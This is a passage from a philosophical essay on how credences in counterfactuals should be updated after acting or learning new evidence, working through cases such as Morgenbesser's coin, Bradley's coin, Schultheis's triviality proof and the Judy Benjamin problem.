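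The result holds even without conditional excluded middle, which Lewis rejected. For decisions, he used counterfactuals about chances, such as "if Mary shot, her chance of hitting would be 0.9", and Fusco extends the proof to these. After Mary shoots, her credence in each such claim equals her earlier credence that the chance has that value given that she shoots. Averaging the chances 0.1 and 0.9, weighted by her credences of 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.26 again.

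It does depend on centering, which some philosophers reject. On Bennett's weaker principle, A □→ C can be false when A and C are both true, because C may be false in another A-world that is as close as the actual one. But A and A □→ C still imply C, so P(A □→ C | A) can't be higher than P(C | A). If Mary's credence starts at 0.74, it would then be at most 0.26 after shooting and at least 0.86 after refraining. Weakening centering therefore doesn't reduce the effect of her act.

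A rise in credence after acting doesn't show that the act causes the outcome. Fusco mentions someone deciding whether to see a therapist, and anxious people see therapists more often. Suppose her credence that she is anxious is 0.3, and she would go with probability 0.6 if she is anxious and 0.1 if she isn't. After she goes, her credence that she would be anxious if she went rises from 0.3 to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72. Her credence that she would have been anxious if she had stayed at home rises by the same amount. Going is evidence that she is anxious, but it gives her no reason to think that therapy makes people anxious.

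All these calculations assume that the agent learns only how she acted. Suppose a guard steps in front of Mary before she decides, and he was equally likely to do so whether or not she had the lesion. She doesn't shoot, but she learns nothing about her brain from this, so her credence should stay at 0.74. If she shoots and sees the bullet hit, she learns C as well as A, and her credence in the counterfactual becomes 1.

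### Evidence about how the process works

Evidence that arrives after you choose is easiest to use when it is about the process that would have produced the outcome. In the earlier example, nobody flipped the coin at noon. Its chance of heads was either 30% or 60%, and your starting credence that it would have landed heads was 0.45. Now someone flips the same coin ten times and gets seven heads.

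Huber (2014), in *What Should I Believe About What Would Have Been the Case?*, describes how observed frequencies bear on hypotheses about chance. By Bayes' theorem, your new credence in each hypothesis is proportional to your old credence in it multiplied by the probability it gives to the result:

P(chance is p | 7 heads in 10) ∝ P(chance is p) · p⁷ · (1 − p)³.

The product p⁷ · (1 − p)³ is about 0.000075 when p is 0.3 and about 0.00179 when p is 0.6. The result was therefore about 24 times as probable if the chance was 60%. Since you began with equal credences, your credence in 60% should now be about 0.96, and your credence that the coin would have landed heads at noon should be

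0.04 × 0.3 + 0.96 × 0.6 ≈ 0.59.

More flips could bring this very close to 0.3 or 0.6, but not outside that range. If you know for certain that the chance was 60%, 0.6 is the right credence, and more data about the coin won't improve on it.

The calculation assumes that the ten flips were independent of one another and had the same chance of heads as the flip at noon would have had. Huber calls such assumptions strong. If someone bent the coin at one o'clock, for example, the afternoon's results would be weak evidence about the flip at noon. The assumptions matter because people usually test a process by observing other instances of it. On James Woodward's account of causal claims, one tests a counterfactual by making its antecedent true and observing what follows. Huber objects that this tests claims about a population, such as people who take ibuprofen, while many counterfactuals concern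 one person on one occasion. An agent wondering about an action she didn't take has the same problem. The best she can do is observe similar cases and judge whether the outcome had the same chance in them as it would have had in hers.

### Morgenbesser's coin and the missed flight

When you learn how an event turned out, your credence can go far beyond any chance that existed when you chose. Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin* describes a version of the coin case in which nothing in the earlier state of the world determines the toss. Pressing a button makes a machine fire a single photon at two slits. The coin lands heads if the photon enters the left slit and tails if it enters the right, and each has a chance of 0.5. Just before Susan presses the button, a man called Lucky could bet on heads but bets on tails instead. His choice has no effect on Susan or the machine. The coin lands heads.

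Before the toss, your credence that Lucky would win if he bet on heads should be 0.5. If the coin then lands heads, most people are sure that he would have won, and if it lands tails, they are just as sure that he would have lost.

Bennett discussed a counterfactual with a different antecedent: if Lucky had pressed the button himself, the coin would have landed heads. The usual verdict is that it could have landed either way. The fact that Susan's toss landed heads is no evidence about how a toss by Lucky would have gone, so credence in this counterfactual stays at 0.5, even though the same news raises credence in the earlier one to 1.

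The traveller who missed her flight is in the same position as Lucky with his bet. In Edgington's story, a rare chance event brought the plane down. Suppose the chance of a crash was one in a million, and that 95% of the people on board died. Before take-off, her credence that she would die if she caught the plane should have been about one in a million. After she hears about the crash, her credence that she would have died if she had caught it should be 0.95.

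Edgington concludes that the relevant quantity is usually still a past chance, but one conditional on more than the act. You go back to a time when A might still have happened. You then take the chance of C given A together with F, where F stands for the later facts that bear on C and are causally independent of A:

credence in A □→ C = expected value of ch(C | A & F).

In the traveller's case, this means discarding the possibilities in which the plane doesn't crash and working out how likely she was to die in the rest. No one could reasonably have had the resulting credence before take-off. But Edgington observes that if someone had warned the traveller, for no good reason, that she would be killed if she caught that plane, we would be inclined to say the warning was right.

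### Which facts to hold fixed

Holding a fact fixed means keeping it in place while you suppose that you acted differently. Schultheis uses an unlit match to show that you can't hold everything fixed. You didn't strike the match at noon, and you are almost certain that it would have lit if you had. If you hold fixed that you didn't strike it, you contradict the supposition that you did. If you drop that fact but hold fixed that the match didn't light, the chance that it would have lit comes out as 0. So you have to give up both the fact that you didn't act and any facts that depend on whether you acted.

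Schultheis suggests adopting Edgington's test, in which you hold fixed history up to the time of the antecedent and any later facts that are causally independent of it. What you hold fixed therefore varies with the antecedent, even when your knowledge stays the same. In an example she takes from Dorr, John has eaten breakfast every day this year. You hold fixed that he ate on Tuesday if you suppose that he forgot breakfast on Wednesday, but not if you suppose that he forgot it on Tuesday.

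Lewis's 1979 ranking of closeness doesn't pick out the right facts, even if rough resemblance to the actual world counts for something. Loewenstein repeats an argument for this by the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer. In the actual world, Lucky bets on tails and loses because the coin lands heads. A world where he bets on heads and the coin lands heads matches the actual world in how the coin landed. A world where he bets on heads and the coin lands tails matches it in that Lucky loses. Either match could have wider effects. If Nixon will press his button when Lucky wins, for example, the world where Lucky loses resembles ours much more. Schaffer proposes counting only facts that are causally independent of the antecedent, which include how the coin landed but not Lucky's loss.

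Statistical independence isn't enough to determine which facts to hold fixed. Lucky's chance of losing is 0.5 whichever way he bets, so his loss is as statistically independent of his bet as the coin is. But if you hold his loss fixed and suppose that he bet on heads, the coin must have landed tails. *Counterfactuals thick and thin*, a forum post, makes the same point with a variable that records only whether your guess and the coin differ. A joint probability distribution over the guess and the coin gives you no reason to hold the coin fixed rather than that variable. You also need to know which things influence which, and a structural causal model contains this information.

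The test has to concern the act's influence on the fact, because a fact can have a great deal to do with an act that doesn't affect it. In Dorr's example, Jones is at the top of a burning building and will soon have to choose between jumping and taking the stairs. He will almost certainly jump if firefighters have set up a net, and almost certainly not if they haven't. Their engine is stuck in traffic. It seems right to say that he would probably die if he jumped. Dorr's formula gives this verdict by averaging over the facts rᵢ that one holds fixed:

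ch(A □→ C) = Σ ch(rᵢ) · ch(C | A & rᵢ).

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a net, and that Jones would jump with probability 0.99 if there is one and 0.01 if there isn't. He would survive the jump with probability 0.95 with a net and 0.05 without. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. The ordinary chance that he survives given that he jumps is about 0.88, because he would hardly ever jump without a net. Jumping doesn't cause a net to be there, so 0.14 is the better estimate of the chance that he would survive if he jumped. If the held-fixed facts are also statistically independent of the act, as in Lucky's case, the formula gives the ordinary conditional chance.

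The causal test has difficult cases too. Paul Noordhof had proposed holding fixed the facts that are probabilistically independent of the antecedent. In *Morgenbesser's coin, counterfactuals and independence*, he replied to Schaffer with the case of a man who takes his hat on a rainy day. The rain didn't cause him to take it, but if the day had been dry, he might have noticed and left it at home. Noordhof argues that Schaffer's test counts the hat as causally independent of the weather and so implies that the man would still have taken it. That seems too strong, because if there was a 30% chance that he would have noticed and left it, a credence of 0.7 that he would still have taken it looks about right. So it is safer to ask whether the act might have affected a fact than whether it would have, and to average over the possibilities where it might have.

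### Admissible evidence

Lewis's Principal Principle applies only to people who have no inadmissible evidence. As Huber reports, Lewis argued that when you set a credence by the chance at a certain time, the full history of the world up to that time and the correct theory of how chances depend on history are both admissible. A report of how the chance process turned out is inadmissible. For example, someone who has seen a fair coin land heads should not give heads a credence of 0.5.

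The date of evidence doesn't settle whether it is admissible. The ten flips took place after noon, but they are admissible because they bear on the noon flip only by giving evidence of its chance. Once you know the chance, they make no further difference. The news that Susan's toss landed heads moves your credence that Lucky would have won from 0.5 to 1, even though you already knew the chance, so it is inadmissible for that counterfactual. But it is admissible for the claim about Lucky pressing the button himself, since it leaves that credence at 0.5. So for counterfactuals, whether evidence is admissible depends on the antecedent as well as the outcome.

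Schulz discusses admissible evidence separately from his version of the Principal Principle for counterfactuals. His account of when counterfactuals are true helps to explain which evidence the principle has to exclude. Andreas (2018), in a review also called *Counterfactuals and Probability*, describes the account as follows. A □→ C is true if C holds in a world selected arbitrarily from the relevant worlds where A holds, with each world counting in proportion to its chance given A. Suppose you didn't enter a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. The probability that the selected world is one where you lose is 0.999, so that should be your credence that you would have lost if you had entered. Inadmissible evidence would then be any evidence about which world was selected that goes beyond those chances.

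Andreas adds that nobody could find out directly which world was selected, and that anyone who did could predict the future. When A is true, the selected world is the actual one, so anyone who knew which world was selected would know how every chance event will turn out. When an act was not taken, the inadmissible evidence people get in practice is news about events that would have happened anyway.

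You can apply this to Morgenbesser's coin in two ways. You can say that the chance of Lucky winning was 0.5 and that you now have inadmissible evidence that overrides it. Or you can follow Edgington and count only worlds where the coin lands heads as relevant, so that the chance of his winning given a bet on heads is 1. Both give the same credence. Edgington's method is more useful where a later fact leaves some uncertainty, as the crash does, because it produces a number, while calling the evidence inadmissible only means that the old chance is no longer the right credence.

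### Objections to using hindsight

Some philosophers deny that Lucky would have won. When Michael Slote reported Morgenbesser's example in 1978, he suggested that Lucky could reply that the coin might have come up differently if he had bet on heads. On this view, the credence stays at 0.5 after the toss. Both sides can conditionalise, but they disagree about P(A □→ C | the coin landed heads), which is 1 if you hold the toss fixed and 0.5 if you don't.

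In *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, Phillips (2007) defends Slote by comparing two games of poker. In both, a player called Doyle folds the three and five of clubs, and then the ace, two and four of clubs appear, which would have given him an unbeatable hand. In the first game, the cards come from a shuffled deck whose order was already settled when Doyle folded, so he is right to think that he would have won. In the second, a truly random device generates the cards after the betting has begun. Phillips says that Doyle would be wrong to think he would have won this game, because the cards are not evidence of any earlier fact that would have been the same if he had stayed in. Holding fixed everything that affected the cards would fix only their chances of appearing, not which cards appeared. Phillips thinks people judge otherwise because they carry over habits that suit a deterministic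 world.

Arif Ahmed argues for the ordinary verdict on the grounds that if one event makes no difference to another, the second would still have happened without the first. Lucky's choice made no difference to the coin, so the coin would still have landed heads. Phillips answered him in *Stuck in the closet*. Loewenstein rejects Ahmed's first premise for random processes. In a world where Lucky bets on heads, the photon still has an equal chance of entering either slit, even though his bet has no effect on it. She adds that the premise would seem true to us even if it were false, because we seldom meet events whose outcomes are both highly uncertain and unaffected by anything we can see. If a basketball player makes a shot that had a 99.9% chance of going in, by contrast, it would almost certainly still have gone in if some irrelevant detail had been different.

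Loewenstein also questions the contrast between Lucky changing his bet and Lucky pressing the button. Schaffer ignores facts that depend on the antecedent because they should be expected to vary with it. But the chance of heads is 0.5 whoever presses, so there is no particular reason to expect the result to change. She asks why resemblance in the outcome should count when Lucky changes his bet but not when he presses the button. A defender of the test can answer that a different bet leaves Susan's toss in place, while Lucky's pressing the button would have replaced it with another toss.

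The test also creates a theoretical problem for the many philosophers who hope to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, because they can't do so if counterfactuals already depend on causal independence. Goodsell (2022) likewise argues in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* that people are wrong to infer from a lack of causal connection that an event would have happened anyway.

Edgington replies to Slote with an example in which you watch a random lottery draw on television and your rival wins. If Slote is right, you can truthfully say that your rival would very probably have lost if you had scratched your nose a minute earlier. Phillips accepts this, calling the remark useless but correct. Most people will find it hard to believe that the remark is correct, and this is probably the best evidence for holding the draw fixed.

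Edgington also argues that we need hindsight to reason about what actually happened. In an example she takes from Frank Jackson, lava from a volcano threatened valley A until an unexpected earthquake diverted it into valley B. A geologist who knows about the earthquake finds valley B submerged and infers that there was an eruption, since an eruption would have had that effect. Phillips replies that the geologist needs only the probability that valley B would be submerged given both an eruption and an earthquake, and can use it without claiming that an eruption alone would have submerged the valley. His reply seems correct, so Edgington's argument doesn't settle the dispute.

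Bennett objects to Edgington's wider theory, on which a credence in a counterfactual is a judgement about an earlier chance. He asks what made a warning about the plane right, if it was right, since nothing in the world before take-off gave the traveller a high chance of dying. Edgington answers that lucky guesses are sometimes right and that later events can overturn the best opinion available beforehand. But then the counterfactual explains why the warning was right, when her theory was supposed to explain counterfactuals through such earlier judgements. The objection affects how one explains the credence of 0.95 more than whether it is correct.

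In everyday cases the two views give similar credences, because few outcomes are random in the way that the photon is. Suppose you are 90% sure that how an ordinary coin landed depended entirely on things your bet wouldn't have affected, and think there is a 10% chance that it was truly random. After it lands heads, Phillips's view gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and Edgington's gives 1. For the traveller, the same doubts would lower the credence from 0.95 to about 0.86. The views differ sharply only when the agent is confident that the event was random.

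### Common mistakes

Alice can make several mistakes in revising her credence of 0.56, which she got by multiplying her 0.8 credence that the mushrooms were poisonous by the 70% chance that poisonous ones would kill her.

1. Ignoring what the act reveals. Suppose Alice has a feel for bad mushrooms that she can't put into words. Even after Boris's warning, she would have eaten these with probability 0.5 if they were harmless, but only 0.1 if they were poisonous. Her refusal should then raise her credence that they were poisonous to 0.72 / 0.82, or about 0.88, and her credence that she would have died to about 0.61.

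2. Counting the same evidence twice. If she refused only because of Boris's warning, her refusal adds nothing, because the 0.8 already takes the warning into account. Her credence should stay at 0.56.

3. Holding fixed what the act would have changed. At midnight Alice feels perfectly well. She can't conclude that she would have felt well if she had eaten, because her health that night depended on what she ate. If Boris had eaten some of the mushrooms and felt well, that would be evidence that they were harmless.

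4. Discarding hindsight. During the night, a flood cuts the only road to the hospital. The 70% figure assumed that she could get treatment, and without it the mushrooms would kill 95% of the people who ate them. Alice's supper had no effect on the flood, so she should hold it fixed. If she also has the feel for bad mushrooms, her credence that she would have died is now about 0.88 × 0.95, or 0.83. That nobody could have foreseen the flood matters to whether eating would have been a reasonable risk, but not to whether she would have survived it.

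## Learning that a counterfactual is true

So far, Alice and the others have learned ordinary facts, such as a laboratory result, a flood or how a coin landed. You can also learn that a counterfactual is true. The coin in Bradley's 2016 paper may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and you have a credence of one third in each. You didn't flip it, and your credence that it would have landed heads if you had is 0.5. Then a source you trust completely tells you that it would have landed heads. Your credence in that claim should go to 1, but it is harder to work out what your credences about the type of coin should become.

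### What the informant could know

How you should update depends a lot on how the informant found out. If she has looked at both sides of the coin, she would tell you "it would have landed heads" only if she had seen two heads, so you should become certain that the coin is two-headed. In effect, she has told you a fact about the coin in the form of a counterfactual. Most real testimony is probably like this. For example, a toxicologist who tells Alice that she would have died is telling her about the mushrooms.

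The difficult case needs an oracle, an informant who would know how the coin would have landed even if it was fair. No ordinary person could know that. If counterfactuals are true or false, what she tells you is possible evidence, and conditionalisation should apply to it. We assume that, given each hypothesis about the coin, your credence in the counterfactual equals the chance of heads under that hypothesis.

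| Coin | Credence before | Chance of heads on a flip | Credence in this coin and "it would have landed heads" | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Fair | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Two-tailed | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column adds up to 1/2, and dividing each of its entries by 1/2 gives the last column. The expected chance of heads is now 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, but your credence that the coin would have landed heads is 1. Skyrms's Thesis requires these two numbers to be equal, so it fails once you conditionalise on the counterfactual.

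The new credences about the coin look right, because they are the ones you would have if someone had flipped the coin once and you had seen it land heads. You should be 5/6 confident that the coin will land heads if someone flips it tomorrow, but that isn't your credence about the flip that the oracle described.

The same thing happens to Alice if the oracle tells her she would have survived the mushrooms. Her credence that they were poisonous was 0.8, and poisonous ones had a 0.7 chance of killing her. Her credence that she would have lived was therefore 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44, of which 0.24 came from the possibility that they were poisonous. So her credence that they were poisonous falls to 0.24 / 0.44, or about 0.55. The expected chance of her dying is then about 0.38, although she is certain she wouldn't have died.

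The oracle's statement goes beyond the chances, so you could call it inadmissible evidence and protect the thesis by limiting it to people who have no such evidence. But people who have learned a counterfactual from a source like this also need a rule.

Bradley's derivation of the thesis assumes that your credence in C, given A and a hypothesis about the chance of C given A, should equal that chance. But suppose the oracle speaks before you have decided whether to flip the coin. Given that you flip it and that it is fair, your credence in heads should be 1, by centering, rather than the 1/2 that the premise gives. Bradley hoped to avoid the notion of admissible evidence by including any extra information in A, so that the chance would take account of it. However, his premise covers only what he calls factual propositions, and the oracle's statement doesn't seem to be one.

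### Schultheis's proof

The problem extends beyond this coin. In 1976 David Lewis proved a similar result about indicatives while attacking Stalnaker's Thesis, the claim that credence in A → C equals credence in C given A. If every rational person satisfied that thesis, both before and after conditionalising, then learning "if Milo is at a picnic, he's in a good mood" would make you certain that Milo is in a good mood, even if you had no idea whether he was at a picnic.

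Schultheis gives a proof for counterfactuals. She assumes that Skyrms's Thesis holds for every rational person. She also assumes closure, which means that rational credences stay rational after you conditionalise on something to which you gave positive credence. Suppose your credence in A □→ C is above 0 and below 1.

1. Anyone rational who is certain of A □→ C must be certain that the chance of C given A was 1. This follows from Skyrms's Thesis, because an average of numbers that are at most 1 can equal 1 only if all the weight is on 1.

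2. Anyone rational who is certain that A □→ C is false must give credence 0 to the chance having been 1, since otherwise the average would be above 0.

3. You could conditionalise on A □→ C. By closure the result would be rational, and you would be certain of A □→ C, so step 1 applies: P(ch(C | A) = 1 | A □→ C) = 1.

4. You could also conditionalise on its negation, and then step 2 applies: P(ch(C | A) = 1 | not-(A □→ C)) = 0.

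5. By the law of total probability, your present credence that the chance was 1 is 1 × P(A □→ C) + 0 × P(not-(A □→ C)). So P(ch(C | A) = 1) = P(A □→ C).

6. Skyrms's Thesis also applies to your present credences, so P(A □→ C) = Σ x · P(ch(C | A) = x). Combining this with step 5 gives P(ch(C | A) = 1) = Σ x · P(ch(C | A) = x).

7. The sum in step 6 already includes 1 × P(ch(C | A) = 1). Everything else in it must therefore add up to 0, which means that you give credence 0 to every chance strictly between 0 and 1.

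So if you are at all unsure about a counterfactual, you have to be certain that the chance was either 0 or 1. You couldn't even suspect that a coin was fair. With Bradley's coin, step 5 would require your credence that the coin is two-headed (1/3) to equal your credence that it would have landed heads (1/2).

The proof works against any rule that sets credence in a counterfactual equal to the expected value of some quantity between 0 and 1, provided that the rule covers all rational people. It doesn't depend on anything special about conditional chance, and it doesn't use centering, conditional excluded middle, or any theory about which worlds are closest. Santorio's replacement for Skyrms's Thesis uses the chance of C under the counterfactual supposition of A, which is also 1/2 for a fair coin. Schulz's counterfactual chances and Bradley's expert would face the same difficulty if their rules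 were unrestricted. You could defer without restriction only to an expert who already knew whether the counterfactual was true.

Step 5 also follows from Hajek's view, on which credence in a counterfactual is credence that the chance was 1. He can accept it because he rejects Skyrms's Thesis and so never reaches step 6. Edgington's view stops the proof earlier, at step 3, because if counterfactuals aren't true or false, there is nothing to conditionalise on.

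### The Conditional Principal Principle

Schultheis keeps conditionalisation and changes the thesis. She begins with a version of the Principal Principle that uses the initial chances, those at the first moment of the world's history. Let P₀ be a reasonable set of credences for someone with no evidence, E your total evidence, and Ch = π the claim that the function π gives the initial chances. Then

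P₀(X | E & Ch = π) = π(X | E).

If you learned what the initial chances were, you should set your credences to those chances conditional on everything you know. This works even if you have evidence about outcomes, because the chances are conditional on that evidence too. For example, the chance of heads given that you saw heads is 1.

For a counterfactual you can't use all your evidence, since it may include the fact that you didn't do A. Schultheis therefore uses only E⁻, the part that you hold fixed when you suppose A. This gives her Conditional Principal Principle:

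P₀(A □→ C | E & Ch = π) = π(C | A & E⁻).

In Morgenbesser's case, this gives the usual credence of 1 that Lucky would have won, because you hold fixed that the coin landed heads.

Schultheis thinks that this version still needs a refinement, because what people mean by a counterfactual depends on the context in which they use it. She adds a label c for the context, and lets what you hold fixed depend on the antecedent too:

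P₀(A □→_c C | E_c & Ch = π) = π(C | A & E_c⁻(A)).

This blocks step 3 of the proof, where you conditionalise on the counterfactual and then apply a rule that covers everyone. After you learn something new, you may hold more fixed, so the same words may express a different claim. The new principle links the claim you make in a context to the chances given what you hold fixed in that context. It implies nothing about someone who has just learned a claim that belongs to an earlier context.

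Before the oracle speaks, you hold fixed only the facts of the set-up, and the principle gives credences in heads of 1, 1/2 and 0 for the two-headed, fair and two-tailed coins. Your overall credence in heads is 0.5, as before. When she tells you that the coin would have landed heads, you conditionalise, which leaves you with credence 2/3 that the coin is two-headed and 1/3 that it is fair. If you also hold fixed what she told you, the relevant chance is the chance of heads given a flip and the truth of her statement. This chance is 1 even if the coin is fair, because a flip and her statement together imply heads by centering. The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 1, which agrees with your credence in the counterfactual.

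If you don't hold the oracle's statement fixed, the average is 5/6 and the conflict returns. Another of Schultheis's conditions, Independence, rules this out by requiring that the evidence you don't hold fixed make no difference to your credence in the counterfactual. Learning that you didn't flip the coin, and that it therefore didn't land heads, meets this condition because your credence stays at 0.5. Learning what the oracle knows moves your credence from 0.5 to 1, so you have to hold that evidence fixed.

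This treatment of the oracle goes beyond what Schultheis proves. She constructs models in which her principles are consistent, but only for evidence about ordinary facts, and she leaves a full proof to later work. The treatment also requires counterfactuals to have chances, since it uses the chance of heads given that one of them is true. The principle gives 1 here only because you have included the answer in what you hold fixed, and you still need conditionalisation to get the 2/3 and 1/3.

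A lottery ticket that you decided not to buy illustrates Schultheis's argument for the principle. Someone else might know only what you hold fixed, namely everything you knew just before you decided. If she knows the chances, her credence that you win given that you buy the ticket should equal the ticket's chance of winning. By a context-sensitive version of Stalnaker's Thesis, that is also her credence in the indicative "if you buy the ticket, you will win". On Schultheis's theory, that indicative expresses the same claim as your later counterfactual, "if you had bought it, you would have won". By Independence, what you have learned since makes no difference to that claim, so your credence in the counterfactual should also equal the ticket's chance of winning.

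The principle also avoids an argument that J. Robert G. Williams published in 2012 against Skyrms's Thesis. Schultheis adapts it to her own principle, starting from someone with no evidence who learns the chances. That person's credence in A □→ C should equal both the chance of A □→ C and the chance of C given A, so these two chances must be equal. Lewis's method for indicatives then implies that the chance of C given A equals the chance of C. This is absurd, because if there is a 10% chance that someone flips a fair coin, the chance that they flip it and get heads is 0.05, while the chance of heads given a flip is 0.5. Schultheis replies that Lewis's method needs a step in which the person holds C fixed, but by assumption this person holds nothing fixed.

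Wu (2022), in *Counterfactual Triviality and Structural Causal Models*, uses structural causal models to argue that two of the four premises in Williams's proof apply to different types of counterfactual. If so, credence in C under the supposition of A is a different quantity in each premise, and the proof isn't valid. Schwarz also thinks the triviality arguments don't establish that credence in a counterfactual differs from credence under a supposition. But he concludes from them that credence under a supposition is less simply connected to ordinary credence than one might have hoped.

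### A proof without chances

Giving up Skyrms's Thesis may not be enough. Santorio, in *General Triviality for Counterfactuals*, proves a result that doesn't mention chance at all. He compares "if A had happened, C would have happened" with "if A had happened, C might have happened", and shows that some plausible premises force you to give them the same credence. The premises are these:

- Your credence in A □→ C equals your credence in C on the counterfactual supposition of A, and your credences in C and not-C on that supposition add up to 1.
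- If you give any credence to the claim that C might have happened, then given that claim, you also give some credence to the claim that C would have happened. Santorio calls this Nonzero.
- If you are certain that it is false that C might not have happened, you are certain that C would have happened.
- If not-C would have happened, it is false that C would have happened, as long as A is possible.
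- Closure holds, as in Schultheis's proof.

Suppose you give some credence to the claim that an unflipped coin would have landed tails but might have landed heads. After you conditionalise on "it would have landed tails", you still give some credence to "it might have landed heads", so by Nonzero you must give some to "it would have landed heads". But you have just ruled that out. So you can't give any credence to the original claim.

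All your credence that the coin would have landed tails must therefore go to possibilities where it is false that it might have landed heads. By the third premise, it certainly would have landed tails in those possibilities. So you must have the same credence that it would have landed tails as you have that it is false that it might have landed heads. Your credence that it would have landed heads is 1 minus your credence that it would have landed tails, so it equals your credence that it might have landed heads.

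For a coin you know to be fair, this would make 1/2 equal to 1. For Bradley's coin, it would make 1/2 equal to 2/3, since heads was possible if the coin was fair or two-headed.

On Lewis's account, "C might have happened" means that it is false that not-C would have happened. The result follows almost immediately from this definition and the first premise. Santorio's proof matters because it also applies to people who reject the definition. Like Schultheis, he conditionalises on a counterfactual. She assumes a link between counterfactuals and chance, but he assumes one between counterfactuals and supposition, which he regards as less controversial.

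Nonzero seems the most doubtful premise once you allow for the oracle. It is very plausible for ordinary people, since it would be strange to be sure that a coin might have landed tails but give no credence to the claim that it would have. But suppose you know the coin is fair and the oracle tells you that it would have landed heads. There was still a 50% chance of tails, and if that is all "might" means, you should be certain both that it might have landed tails and that it wouldn't have. Santorio considers the reply that "might" is ambiguous, and answers that people can't hear any reading of such sentences on which Nonzero fails. That seems right for people who know only the chances, but closure extends Nonzero to people who know more, such as someone who has heard from the oracle.

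He also doubts that a change of context can help, because the interpretation of a counterfactual doesn't normally depend on what anyone knows. Schultheis disagrees because she thinks what you hold fixed depends on what you know.

### When the source gives only a probability

An informant may give you odds instead of a definite answer. Philosophers have mostly discussed this for indicative conditionals, using an example that Bas van Fraassen published in 1981. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, has landed in unfamiliar country. It is divided equally into Red Territory and Blue Territory, and each of these is divided equally into a Second Company area and a Headquarters area. She gives credence 1/4 to each of the four quadrants. She then learns by radio only that if she is in Red Territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Second Company area.

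*Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019) sets out three conditions that her new credences apparently must meet. R stands for Red Territory, S for the Second Company area, P for her old credences and Q for her new ones. First, Q(S | R) should be 3/4. Second, Q(R) should still be 1/2, since the message doesn't seem to tell her whether she is in Red Territory. Third, her credences conditional on each of "R and S", "R and not-S" and "not-R" should stay the same.

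She can't reach this result by conditionalising on "either I'm not in Red Territory or I'm in the Second Company area". That would rule out the Red Headquarters area, which the message leaves open, and lower her credence in Red Territory to 1/3. Using Jeffrey's rule to give this either-or claim a new credence below 1 doesn't work in general either. If the message had given even odds, she would have learned nothing new, because her credence in S given R was already 1/2. But her credence in the either-or claim was 3/4, so setting it to 1/2 would have changed her credences for no reason.

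Adams conditionalisation, a rule that Richard Bradley proposed in 2005, meets all three conditions. When a message changes your credence in C given A, your new credence in any claim X is

Q(X) = P(A & C & X) · Q(C | A) / P(C | A) + P(A & not-C & X) · Q(not-C | A) / P(not-C | A) + P(not-A & X).

For Judy, A is R and C is S:

- Red, Second Company: 1/4 × (3/4) / (1/2) = 3/8.
- Red, Headquarters: 1/4 × (1/4) / (1/2) = 1/8.
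- Blue: 1/2, with 1/4 for each quadrant as before.

Judy's credence that she is in Red Territory is 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, and three quarters of that is in the Second Company area. McNamara (2024), in *Learning 'If'*, points out that Bradley's rule is the reverse of Jeffrey's. Jeffrey's rule changes your credences in some claims and keeps your credences conditional on them, while Bradley's changes a conditional credence and keeps your credence in the condition. McNamara proves that the two rules agree if you describe the possibilities finely enough for A → C to be true or false in each. Judy can then apply Jeffrey's rule to the conditional itself, so she doesn't need a new rule.

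### Changing your credences as little as possible

Another approach is to choose the new credences that satisfy Q(S | R) = 3/4 and are otherwise as close as possible to the old ones. The difficulty is that there are many ways to measure closeness. Eva and colleagues consider a large family of measures that all agree with Jeffrey's rule when the new information is about the probability of a single claim. These measures disagree about Judy. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which lowers her credence in Red Territory to about 0.467. Two others in the family, the Hellinger distance and the chi-squared divergence, lower it to about 0.483 and 0.444. The inverse Kullback-Leibler divergence,

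Σ P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w)),

where w ranges over the possibilities, leaves it at 1/2 and gives the same answer as Adams conditionalisation.

Eva and colleagues defend the inverse divergence by appealing to accuracy. Suppose you measure the inaccuracy of your credences by the negative logarithm of the credence you gave to the possibility that turns out to be actual. Judy should then choose, from the credences that fit the message, those she expects to be least inaccurate, judging by her old credences. This is the same as minimising the inverse divergence. No other measure in the family matches a scoring rule on which everyone expects their own credences to do best. The argument is less persuasive if you prefer a different measure of inaccuracy, such as squared error. Eva and colleagues reply that the fit with Jeffrey's rule is itself a reason to prefer the logarithmic measure.

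Minimising the inverse divergence alone never changes your credence in the antecedent, but learning a conditional sometimes should. In an example from Eva and colleagues, a scientist, Lena, learns that one of her hypotheses makes an experimental result very likely, when she had thought it made the result unlikely. If she already expects that result, she should become more confident in the hypothesis, and if she expects the opposite, less confident. Eva and colleagues therefore add a constraint. When learning a conditional raises your credence in C given A, your credence in A should rise if your credence in C was above 1/2, fall if it was below 1/2, and stay the same if it was exactly 1/2. You then minimise the inverse divergence subject to this constraint.

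Günther and Trpin (2022) object in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals* that the constraint gives wrong answers. In one example, you think the organisers are unlikely to cancel tomorrow's match, and someone tells you that they will cancel it if it rains. Under the constraint, you should become less confident that it will rain. In another, Bob knows that Laura regularly performs a rain dance, and he expects one tomorrow. He then hears that she will do one if it is sunny. The constraint would make him more confident that it will be sunny.

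They also use an older example about Harry, who sees his friend Sue buying a ski outfit. He thinks it unlikely that she passed a recent exam. Then he hears that if she passed, her father will take her on a ski vacation. The outfit suggests that she passed, so his credence that she passed should go up. But the constraint would lower it, because he had thought a ski vacation unlikely. Earlier in their paper, Eva and colleagues get the right answer for a version in which the conditional is certain by having Harry conditionalise on the outfit as well, but their constraint doesn't take a third fact like the outfit into account.

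Günther and Trpin allow that the constraint may suit evidential conditionals, where the consequent bears on whether the antecedent is true, but they think it fails for causal ones. They find that letting the agent first take account of every other relevant fact doesn't solve the problem with the match. The constraint doesn't seem to account for why you have your credence in C. If you think a cancellation unlikely only because you think rain unlikely, the conditional gives you no reason to change your mind about the weather. It does give you a reason if you have separate evidence that the match will go ahead, perhaps from someone who has seen a better forecast.

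### From indicatives to counterfactuals

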